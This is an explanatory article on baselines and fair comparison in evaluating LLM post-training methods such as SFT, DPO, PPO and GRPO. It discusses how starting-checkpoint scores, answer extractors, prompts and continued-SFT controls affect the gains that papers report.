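# Baselines and Fair Comparison in Evaluating Post-Training Methods for Large Language Models

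## What does a comparison between post-training methods measure?

Post-training is the stage of a language model's development after pre-training on a large body of text. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns that model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Researchers have proposed dozens of competing methods for it. A typical paper introduces a new method and reports that a model trained with it scores higher than another model. What a reader can conclude from that result depends heavily on where the other model started, what data it saw, how much effort went into tuning it and how it was scored.

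Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates what post-training changes by prompting two models with the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then moves on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right name. Much of what post-training changes is the form of the output, which already makes scores from before and after it awkward to compare.

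### The stages and their algorithms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format and some basic skills.

Preference optimization works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a person or another model has marked one as better. The older route takes two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $r$, a network that gives a numerical score to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so that the better answer $y_w$ scores above the worse answer $y_l$:

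$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then has the language model $\pi$ sample its own answers and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

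The second term penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model the run starts from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the reward-model loss removes $r$ altogether, because the rescaling constant is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

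$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l)\big], \qquad q_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $q_w$ and $q_l$ measure how much the probabilities of the better and the worse answer have risen or fallen since training began. The loss depends only on the ratio of $q_w$ to $q_l$, and it falls as that ratio grows. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that the probability of the better answer can fall during training, as long as that of the worse answer falls faster.

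Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a program in the place of the reward model. The program checks the final answer to a maths problem, for example, and returns one or zero. A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores every answer against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

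Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. Chaudhry (2026) concludes in *Is it RL or Data?* that GRPO is a data filter as well as an algorithm, since it learns only from prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

Developers run these stages in sequence. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The model a developer releases at the end of its own sequence is commonly called an instruct model. A researcher with a new method may start from the base model, an SFT model or an instruct model, and the weights they start from are called the starting checkpoint.

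### Baselines, controls and ablations

A baseline is the model or method against which the authors compare the new method's score. The term "control" is narrower and means a run that keeps everything in the new method except the ingredient the authors believe matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an ablation as a controlled experiment that isolates one component while the rest stays fixed. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems plan such experiments, includes replacing or adding a component as well as removing one. An ablation of the central ingredient is a control, but authors also ablate secondary components that their claims don't depend on.

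The difference between two models' scores estimates the joint effect of everything that differs between the models and between the ways of testing them. This includes the algorithm in the paper's title, but also the starting checkpoint, the training data, the amount of tuning, the compute and the test procedure.

Results from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, show how misleading a comparison can be when both the algorithm and the data differ. Starting from one 13-billion-parameter SFT model, they trained with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks. PPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, reached 62.2, and DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements, reached 57.8. If two separate papers had reported these numbers, a reader would have put PPO 4.4 points ahead. But DPO on UltraFeedback reached 61.0,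 so on that dataset the algorithm accounts for 1.2 points and the data for the other 3.2. PPO on HH-RLHF reached 57.9, so on that dataset the algorithm accounts for 0.1 points and the data for the other 4.3. Even a clean experiment therefore measures the effect of an algorithm with a given dataset, and the effect may change with another dataset. Averaged over all five datasets, PPO led by 0.7 points.

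The starting checkpoint can also affect the result. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a model trained with SFT on diverse, non-repeated examples scored about 5% lower than one trained on repeated data, but 5.94% higher after both had gone through reinforcement learning. Anyone who ran one method from the first checkpoint and a rival from the second would have mistaken a gap caused by the SFT data for a difference between the methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, complains that such mismatched comparisons are normal in the literature, since each new algorithm is presented with its own base models, datasets and tests.

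What a comparison should hold fixed depends partly on what counts as part of the method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) starts two runs from one pre-training checkpoint, one with reinforcement learning and one with SFT on correct solutions, and treats the difference as the effect of the training objective. But the training text also differs, because the SFT run learns from solutions in the dataset while the reinforcement learning run learns from answers the model has sampled itself. This doesn't confound the comparison if sampling counts as part of reinforcement learning. Testing whether the self-generated text explains the difference would require another run, with SFT on the model's own correct answers.

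### Four kinds of claim

Papers on post-training make several different claims, often in the same abstract, and a baseline that supports one claim may be useless for another.

| Claim | Baseline it needs | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It works at all | The starting checkpoint, tested in the same way | Whether any other training would have done as well |
| This ingredient matters | A control that lacks only the ingredient | Whether the whole method beats its rivals |
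| It beats existing methods | A strong competitor, correctly built and tuned, from the same starting checkpoint | Which ingredient produced the lead |
| It is worth its cost | A cheap alternative at equal cost | Whether the order holds at another budget |

Chaudhry's experiment is small, but it has a run for each row. The task is a procedural counting problem with a single integer as its answer, and the starting checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Base, solves 67.3% of the 300 test problems. GRPO on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty raises this by 11.5 points to 78.8%, averaged over three seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness). For the controls, Chaudhry kept the GRPO recipe and the prompts but changed the reward. The model fell to 47.7% with a coin flip as the reward, and to 63.7% with a reward for stating any final answer. Both scores are below the starting checkpoint's, so the correctness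 check appears essential, though each control was a single run.

The competing method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. It reached 69.6%. Chaudhry tried nine hyperparameter settings (learning rate and number of passes over the data) for it on each prompt set, but used only one borrowed recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of the competing method is unlikely to explain GRPO's 9.2-point lead. Both methods had 19,200 sampled answers to work with, but GRPO processed 23.0 million training tokens against 15.9 million and took 300 optimizer steps against 1,992, so any claim that two methods used equal resources has to specify which resource was equal.

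The evidence is thin in other respects. It comes from a single-author preprint with one synthetic task and one base model, and Chaudhry added this comparison after seeing the test results. The preregistered comparison used a subset of the prompts, on which GRPO led by 10.9 points but also drew more samples. Readers can still tell from the paper which number supports which claim.

### What two founding papers compared with

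Accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right, suits tasks with a checkable answer. For tasks without one, such as writing summaries or giving advice, researchers use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate of 50% means a tie. The result depends on both models and on the judge, which may be biased. A third quantity, KL divergence, measures how far training has moved a model $\pi$ from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers $y$ sampled from the trained model for prompts $x$, and it is zero when training has changed nothing. If two models earn the same reward, researchers generally prefer the one that has moved less, because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

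Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, established the sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO. Their baselines were

- GPT-3, the base model;
- GPT-3 with a prefix of examples that put it into an instruction-following mode;
- GPT-3 after SFT on demonstrations written by their labellers;
- the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN and on T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions.

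The second item shows how much a modest effort to improve the baseline can matter. Two authors each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 on 85% of prompts and to prompted GPT-3 on 71%. They preferred it to the FLAN and T0 models on 78% and 79%, so a good prompt improved GPT-3 more than either of those fine-tuning sets did. The test prompts came from users of early InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the authors repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The results did not change much.

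The paper also contains a proper ablation of the ordinary pre-training updates that the final InstructGPT models mix into PPO. Leaving these out made little difference to the labellers' preferences, but performance on public benchmarks fell further, so the updates protect older abilities and do little for helpfulness. The effect of moving from SFT to PPO is less well isolated, because that step added both a new algorithm and new human data (rankings on 33,000 prompts), and no baseline was fine-tuned on the highest-ranked answers. This hardly matters for the paper's main claim, that training on human feedback works, but it would matter for a claim that PPO in particular was needed.

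Rafailov and colleagues did include that missing run, SFT on the preferred answer of each pair, and called it Preferred-FT. They also compared their method with zero-shot and two-shot prompting, the SFT model, an "unlikelihood" loss that raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse, PPO with a learned reward, PPO with the true reward where one existed, and best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Not every baseline appeared in every task.

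In the first task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs at different strengths of constraint, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had the true reward. The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the models' summaries against human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, which was PPO's best setting. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model, which suggests that the preferred answers alone do not explain the gain, at least on this task.

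The third task, single-turn dialogue, gives weaker evidence that DPO beats existing methods. The DPO paper tested a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base model, so it used best-of-128 as a "rough proxy" for PPO. The reason for this substitution is that best-of-N pursues the same reward without delicate training. DPO matched or beat best-of-128, but that result cannot show how it would have compared with a well-trained PPO model. A year later, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets in their comparison. They used a different starting model, data and tests, so the two papers do not strictly contradict each other.

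## Was the starting model measured correctly?

The simplest test of whether a post-training method works is to subtract the starting checkpoint's score from the trained model's. An error in either score distorts the gain equally, but the starting score is easier to get wrong, because a model that hasn't learned to answer in the expected form can solve a problem and get no credit for it.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ends by stating in plain text that option B, 5 m/s, is correct. A version trained with RLVR also picks B, but puts the letter inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command for drawing a box around a result. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 such questions, the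 measured gain from RLVR is 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that accepts either form, using the same outputs.

### How a correct answer goes missing

To score a model on a maths benchmark, an evaluator puts each question into a prompt, lets the model generate text up to a maximum length, uses a program called an answer extractor to look for the final answer, and compares the result with the answer key. Each of these steps can lower the starting checkpoint's score.

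The prompt often includes a chat template, the fixed wording and markers that show a model where the question ends and its answer should begin. Instruct models depend on their templates. For a base model, the template can determine whether it answers the question or continues the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) therefore tried different templates on six base models and picked the most suitable one for each. The best choice may be no template at all. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Base without one, and the model's score changed significantly from one template to another.

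The evaluator also chooses between zero-shot prompting, which shows the model no worked examples, and few-shot prompting, which shows it a handful first. A base model can pick up from these examples that it is meant to answer and what an answer looks like.

Generation settings can also distort the starting model's score. A short output limit cuts off models that ramble or reason at length, and any answer they would have reached after the cutoff counts as wrong. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, may suit one model but not another. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, adds that evaluators often give the trained model and the baseline unequal budgets, and that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a model that always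 guesses has an advantage over one that sometimes abstains.

These faults can lower the starting checkpoint's score more than the trained model's, which inflates the gain. RLVR rewards a model only when the checker finds a correct answer in its output, so training teaches the model to finish within the limit and to put its answer where the checker can find it. Learning this format also helps the trained model on the test if the test uses the same prompt and a similar checker.

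### Seven papers and their starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compared each paper's "before" score with figures for the same model from either the official Qwen releases or the standardized evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores than these sources. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the outside figure for its starting model. The paper concluded that better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced the same improvement without training.

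The suspected faults vary by paper. According to a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* tested its starting model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in a format the model couldn't follow. In the usual boxed format, the untrained model did better than the trained one. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its starting model zero-shot, although the model's official few-shot score was at least as high as the score after training.

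The best-known case concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a paper mainly about training with meaningless rewards, reported that training with correct rewards raised the model's score by 28.8 points, from about 49% to about 78%. Hochlehnert and colleagues, using a standardized evaluation, measured the same starting checkpoint at 64.3%. If that is the right starting point, the gain is about 13.5 points, less than half the published one. *Spurious Rewards* also reported that rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 16.4 points, to about 65%, which is roughly what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured before any training.

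Soon after the critics published, one reader raised a serious objection to this arithmetic. The critics had taken the "before" score from one evaluation and the "after" score from another. A better evaluation might add 15 points to both models' scores, which would leave the published gain unchanged. The reader also pointed out that Qwen's own paper reports only 55.4% for the base model with four worked examples, which makes 49% look less strange. The critics replied that Qwen's figure is for the full MATH test set and so isn't comparable, and that two other papers had found 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500. They agreed that running both models in one setup would be better, but they knew of no released checkpoints for the trained models in the seven papers.

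Results from other models make a uniform 15-point shift unlikely. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three public models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using the same setup in which the starting checkpoint scored 64.3%.

| "Before" and "after" scores on MATH-500 | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from *Spurious Rewards* (correct rewards) | about 49 | about 78 | 28.8 |
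| Before from the standardized evaluation, after from *Spurious Rewards* | 64.3 | about 78 | about 13.5 |
| Both from the standardized evaluation (three other trained models) | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 12.2 to 15.1 |

If the standardized setup added 15 points to every model's score, the model from *Spurious Rewards* would score about 93%, well above the three comparable models and above the 82.9% of Qwen's own instruct model. It seems much more likely that the better setup mainly helps the untrained model. This suggests that the gain was real but about half as large as published, though the evidence is indirect because nobody in this exchange re-tested the disputed checkpoint.

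Another of the seven papers shows that even careful authors can end up with a low starting score. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Wang and colleagues used the Qwen developers' official evaluation code, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting checkpoint at 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs. With that starting score, the gain falls from 37.6 points to about 22. Wang and colleagues themselves say that some of the single-problem gains, and a large part of the gain from training on a full dataset, may come mainly from fixing the format of the answers.

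### How far the settings move a score

Besides re-testing published models, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a fixed model's score depends on how it is tested. They ran nine openly available reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on MATH-500 and two contests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). Their default setup used a temperature of 0.8, a limit of 32,768 tokens and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They averaged ten runs on each contest and three on MATH-500, then varied the settings.

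| Setting | What they compared | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation framework | Two software packages, lighteval and evalchemy | None for one model, 4.5 points for another on AIME 2024 |
| Prompt | Maths prompt in the chat template, template only, neither | Worst with neither, especially for instruction-tuned models |
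| Output limit | Shorter and longer limits | Lower when the limit cuts answers off |

Some of these effects are as large as the gains papers report for new methods. The largest ones need some caution, because 8 points on AIME 2024 is only two or three problems, and scores on such a small test vary a good deal between identical runs. The effects also depend on the model. For example, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports similar results at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.

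A more important limitation for this question is that none of the nine models is a base model. All had been trained with SFT on reasoning examples, and some also with reinforcement learning. The prompt results in particular don't carry over to base models, because Hochlehnert and colleagues note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. Using the same prompt for the starting model and the post-trained model can put either at a disadvantage.

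A standardized evaluation also doesn't guarantee a sensible starting score. In the same tables, the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 3.3% on MATH-500, while its instruct version gets 57.5%. Lyu found that almost all of this base model's outputs ran until they hit a 2,048-token limit. The low score probably reflects a failure to deliver answers more than an inability to do the maths, so a method that raised it to 30% might have taught the model little beyond when to end its output.

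### Separating format from reasoning

The critique of the seven papers relied on scores from different evaluations. Two studies from 2026 avoid that problem by scoring the same outputs in more than one way.

Lyu generated outputs from released base models and their RLVR-trained successors, then scored each output with extractors copied from public code and with a single extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in plain text. Let $g_{\text{rep}}$ be the gain according to the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ the gain according to the more flexible one. The share of the reported gain that comes from format is

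$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with trained versions all from the SimpleRL project, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the flexible one. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors. The share was 77% when a sample of the responses was read instead by language models that saw neither the answer key nor the extractors' verdicts. When the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer, the share was still 79%.

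This confirms the suspicion about parsing, but only for some tests. On free-form maths problems such as those in MATH-500, both the base and the trained models put nearly all their readable answers in boxes, so extractors that look only for boxes found almost no format gain. Strict parsing is therefore unlikely to explain every low MATH-500 score, and the template or the generation settings may matter more there. Format also accounted for almost none of the reported multiple-choice gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. The 82% is not an estimate of how far published results are inflated, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests for which the extractors' developers don't use them. The choice of extractor can still matter a lot. For the same pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains from the public extractors differed by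 a median of 15 points.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at what happens during training. Their main starting checkpoint was a small instruct model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the reward required a correct answer inside a box or a pair of tags. They recorded strict accuracy (the answer is correct and in the required wrapper), lenient accuracy (the answer is correct wherever it appears) and the tag rate (the share of outputs with a valid wrapper). The three are roughly related by

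$$\text{strict accuracy} \approx \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}$$

A short run of reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but this probably reflects a higher tag rate more than greater ability. The tag rate rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within the margin of error. Even with lenient accuracy fixed at 27.5%, the higher tag rate would have raised the product of the two from 2.5% to 14.7%. GRPO training on GSM8K problems produced a similar pattern on MATH-500, a test the model had not trained for, raising strict accuracy by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

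Du and colleagues then looked for features (directions in the model's internal activations) that training had strengthened. Many of these were active on step breaks, arithmetic operators and answer delimiters. When they added the strengthened features to the starting checkpoint's activations, without changing its weights, strict accuracy reached 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning.

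After 2,000 further steps, however, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the tag rate from 10.8% to 98.3%. The 10.8-point gain in lenient accuracy is hard to attribute to formatting. The format changed early and correct answers increased slowly, so a short experiment is likely to give a misleading idea of what reinforcement learning teaches.

Format learning is still useful to a developer whose software reads answers from a box, and training is a legitimate way to get a model that fills the box. But presenting the improvement as better reasoning is a problem, because a prompt with a few examples might have produced it too.

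### What a base model's score means

Even with the right settings, a base model's score may not measure reasoning. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that pre-training teaches a model to produce likely text, which isn't always a correct answer. A textbook may follow a question with a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. An extractor that takes the first letter would record an error in reasoning, although the model never offered C as its answer.

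They tested the idea with simple logic problems. One type of prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid continuation is that Sam made dinner. The other type replaces the second sentence with "Sam made dinner." It does not follow that Ann had lunch, but a model that just completes the pattern will write that she did. Thirteen base models with up to 32 billion parameters were given 7,600 prompts of each type. Most of them completed the pattern in both cases, so an evaluator who used only the valid prompts would have mistaken pattern completion for logical reasoning.

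The experiment shows that a base model's right answers can be accidental, but not that post-training fixes this, because the prompts were not given to instruct models. The broader argument still matters for before-and-after comparisons. If a base model doesn't reliably attempt the question, its score reflects both its ability and how often it makes an attempt, and so does any gain over that score. Chan and colleagues accept developers' common argument that base scores are useful for tracking progress because they predict scores after post-training, but point out that this doesn't show how much of an improvement is reasoning and how much is instruction-following.

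They also doubt that few-shot prompting is a remedy, since a model may copy superficial features of the examples, such as their format. That worry is reasonable when the question is whether base models reason, but it matters less when the question is what training added. If copying the format of a few examples is enough for the starting checkpoint to answer correctly, it didn't need training to do so.

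### Measuring the starting checkpoint fairly

The first requirement is to run the starting model and the post-trained model through the same evaluation, with the same questions, software, hardware and scoring rules, and a generous output limit. A "before" score copied from another paper doesn't meet this requirement.

Comparisons can be unfair even when both models are tested with identical settings. In Du and colleagues' results on MATH-500, few-shot examples raised the starting checkpoint's score from 36.0% to 45.2% but lowered the trained model's from 61.4% to 45.0%. On GSM8K, the examples raised the starting checkpoint's score from 39.6% to 74.8% and lowered the trained model's from 76.0% to 73.2%. The apparent gain from training therefore depends on which of these scores are compared.

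| Prompting | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models zero-shot | 36.4 points | 25.4 points |
| Both models few-shot | −1.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Each model with its better prompt | 1.2 points | 16.2 points |

The last row is the most informative for a claim about reasoning, because it compares the best that each model can do with simple prompting. Training appears to have added almost nothing on GSM8K beyond what examples in the prompt could supply, but a substantial amount on MATH-500. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a zero-shot trained model with a few-shot starting checkpoint isn't entirely fair, but they argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

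Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then holding them fixed across tasks. The tuning should use questions outside the final test. Otherwise the evaluator is choosing whichever setting happened to score highest on the test questions, and the model tried with more settings will tend to look better.

Results should include both strict and lenient accuracy, since the gap between them shows how much accuracy a model loses because of its answer format. The lenient extractor still has to be conservative. Lyu's extractor accepts an answer only where the model explicitly states one, and counts an output without a readable answer as wrong. If it skipped such outputs, a model could raise its score by failing to answer the hard questions.

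Much of this is easy to check afterwards if authors publish their models' outputs. Chandak and colleagues ask for the trained checkpoints and every output behind the reported scores. Anyone with the outputs can try a different extractor on an ordinary computer, as Lyu did. Testing another template or temperature also requires the checkpoints. Without them, researchers arguing over Qwen2.5-Math-7B could only compare numbers from different papers.

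## Why is beating the base model and its fine-tuned version not enough?

Suppose an evaluator has tested both models fairly, and the new method still scores well above the SFT model it started from. The improvement is real, but it says little about the method's algorithm, because a later training stage usually adds other things as well:

- data, in the form of prompts and answers that the SFT model never saw;
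- training steps;
- supervision from a judge, a program that checks answers or a stronger teacher model;
- tuning, if the authors try several settings for their own method and leave the SFT model as it is.

The gain over the SFT model is the combined effect of everything the new method changes. In one experiment in *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that run post-training experiments, an agent added worked reasoning to its training data and also switched on packing, which fits several short examples into one training sequence. The agent could not tell which of the two changes was responsible for any difference in the score. TrainExplorer's agents therefore change one component at a time.

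Supervision from a stronger model can produce a large gain without a new algorithm. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 77.1% on MATH-500 and OpenThinker-7B, the same model after SFT on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, at 88.3%. SFT is a long-established algorithm, so readers would credit the 11-point gain to the data. But if a paper had introduced the same data with a new loss function, a comparison with the starting checkpoint could not have shown which of the two caused the gain.

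Beating the SFT model also does little to rank methods, because almost any competent method can do it. All three public models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at least 12 points on MATH-500, and in a comparison of eight preference methods, all eight far exceeded SFT. The difficulty depends on how much training the starting checkpoint has already had. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The starting checkpoint scored 84.9% on MATH-500, and the nine models scored between 84.1% and 87.9%. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. A gain over a checkpoint like that is more impressive, but it still doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

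### A worked example

In a hypothetical paper, researchers start from an SFT model, collect 20,000 new maths problems and train the model on them with a new reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Invented score | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model (the starting checkpoint) | 50 | 12 |
| SFT continued on correct answers to the new problems | 57 | 5 |
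| Established method (GRPO) on the new problems | 61 | 1 |
| New method on the new problems | 62 | – |

The authors could truthfully report a gain of 12 points. But continuing SFT on the new problems produces seven of those points without reinforcement learning, and GRPO produces four more without the new algorithm. That leaves one point, which might disappear if the authors tuned GRPO as carefully as their own method or repeated the runs with other seeds.

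If a paper reported only the first and last rows, readers couldn't tell this result from one in which continued SFT and GRPO both stayed at 50 and the new algorithm produced all 12 points. Even with all four rows, we can't divide the gain exactly, because one algorithm may make better use of the new problems than another.

Continued SFT, the second row, controls for the new data and the extra training. It starts from the same checkpoint as the new method and uses the same prompts, paired with good answers to imitate. For preference data, these are the preferred answers, as in the Preferred-FT baseline of the DPO paper. For RLVR, they can be the model's own correct answers, as in Chaudhry's rejection-sampling run. *ReFT* (2024), an early paper on reinforcement learning for maths, compared a run that switched to reinforcement learning after an SFT warm-up with one that continued SFT, both with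 the same number of passes over the data.

A lead over this control suggests that something besides good answers matters, such as learning from bad answers or from fresh samples. Established methods can learn from these too, so the third row is also necessary.

Continued SFT sometimes makes a model worse. The new method's lead over the control is then larger than its lead over the starting checkpoint, so comparing it with the control can overstate its benefit. This happened in the best-known comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning.

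### The dispute over SFT and generalization

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

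After a first round of SFT, the authors continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute.

| Task under the changed rules | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

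(The card-game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the accuracy of single steps.)

This is a better design than a plain comparison with the SFT model, because it includes continued SFT at matched compute. The study also includes ten more SFT runs on the image version of the card game, which varied the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) lists studies by other researchers in which reinforcement learning also carried over better than SFT, both to unfamiliar document types and to medical questions, where the difference was 8 points.

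But most of the gap in the table exists because the SFT runs collapsed. In text navigation, reinforcement learning finished 90.5 points ahead of SFT but only 11.0 points ahead of the shared checkpoint. Whether the result applies to SFT in general depends on why those runs collapsed.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that the model ignored the rules in the prompt because those rules had never varied during training. To test this, they told the model to use new names for the four moves but gave credit only for the old names. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, so it could solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use the new names.

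They then changed the SFT data in two ways. They varied the prompts, for instance by giving the four moves random names in every example, and replaced bare answers with worked reasoning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, hardest puzzles | Card game, J/Q/K count as 5 or 7 | Card game, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 23–25% | 2% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 84–92% | 9% | 70–71% | 3% |
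| SFT on reasoning | 22–80% | 28% | 90% | 80% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97–100% | 40% | 93% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning after a short SFT warm-up | 55–76% | 10% | 80–87% | 69% |

Reinforcement learning clearly beats the original SFT run in every column except the hardest puzzles, but it loses to the best SFT run in every column. The first four rows use the same algorithm, so a conclusion about SFT drawn from the first row alone would be wrong.

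However, the result is less favourable to SFT than it looks, because the worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Without those examples, SFT with varied prompts still beat reinforcement learning on the renamed moves, but on the card game with larger numbers it scored 3%, compared with 69% for reinforcement learning.

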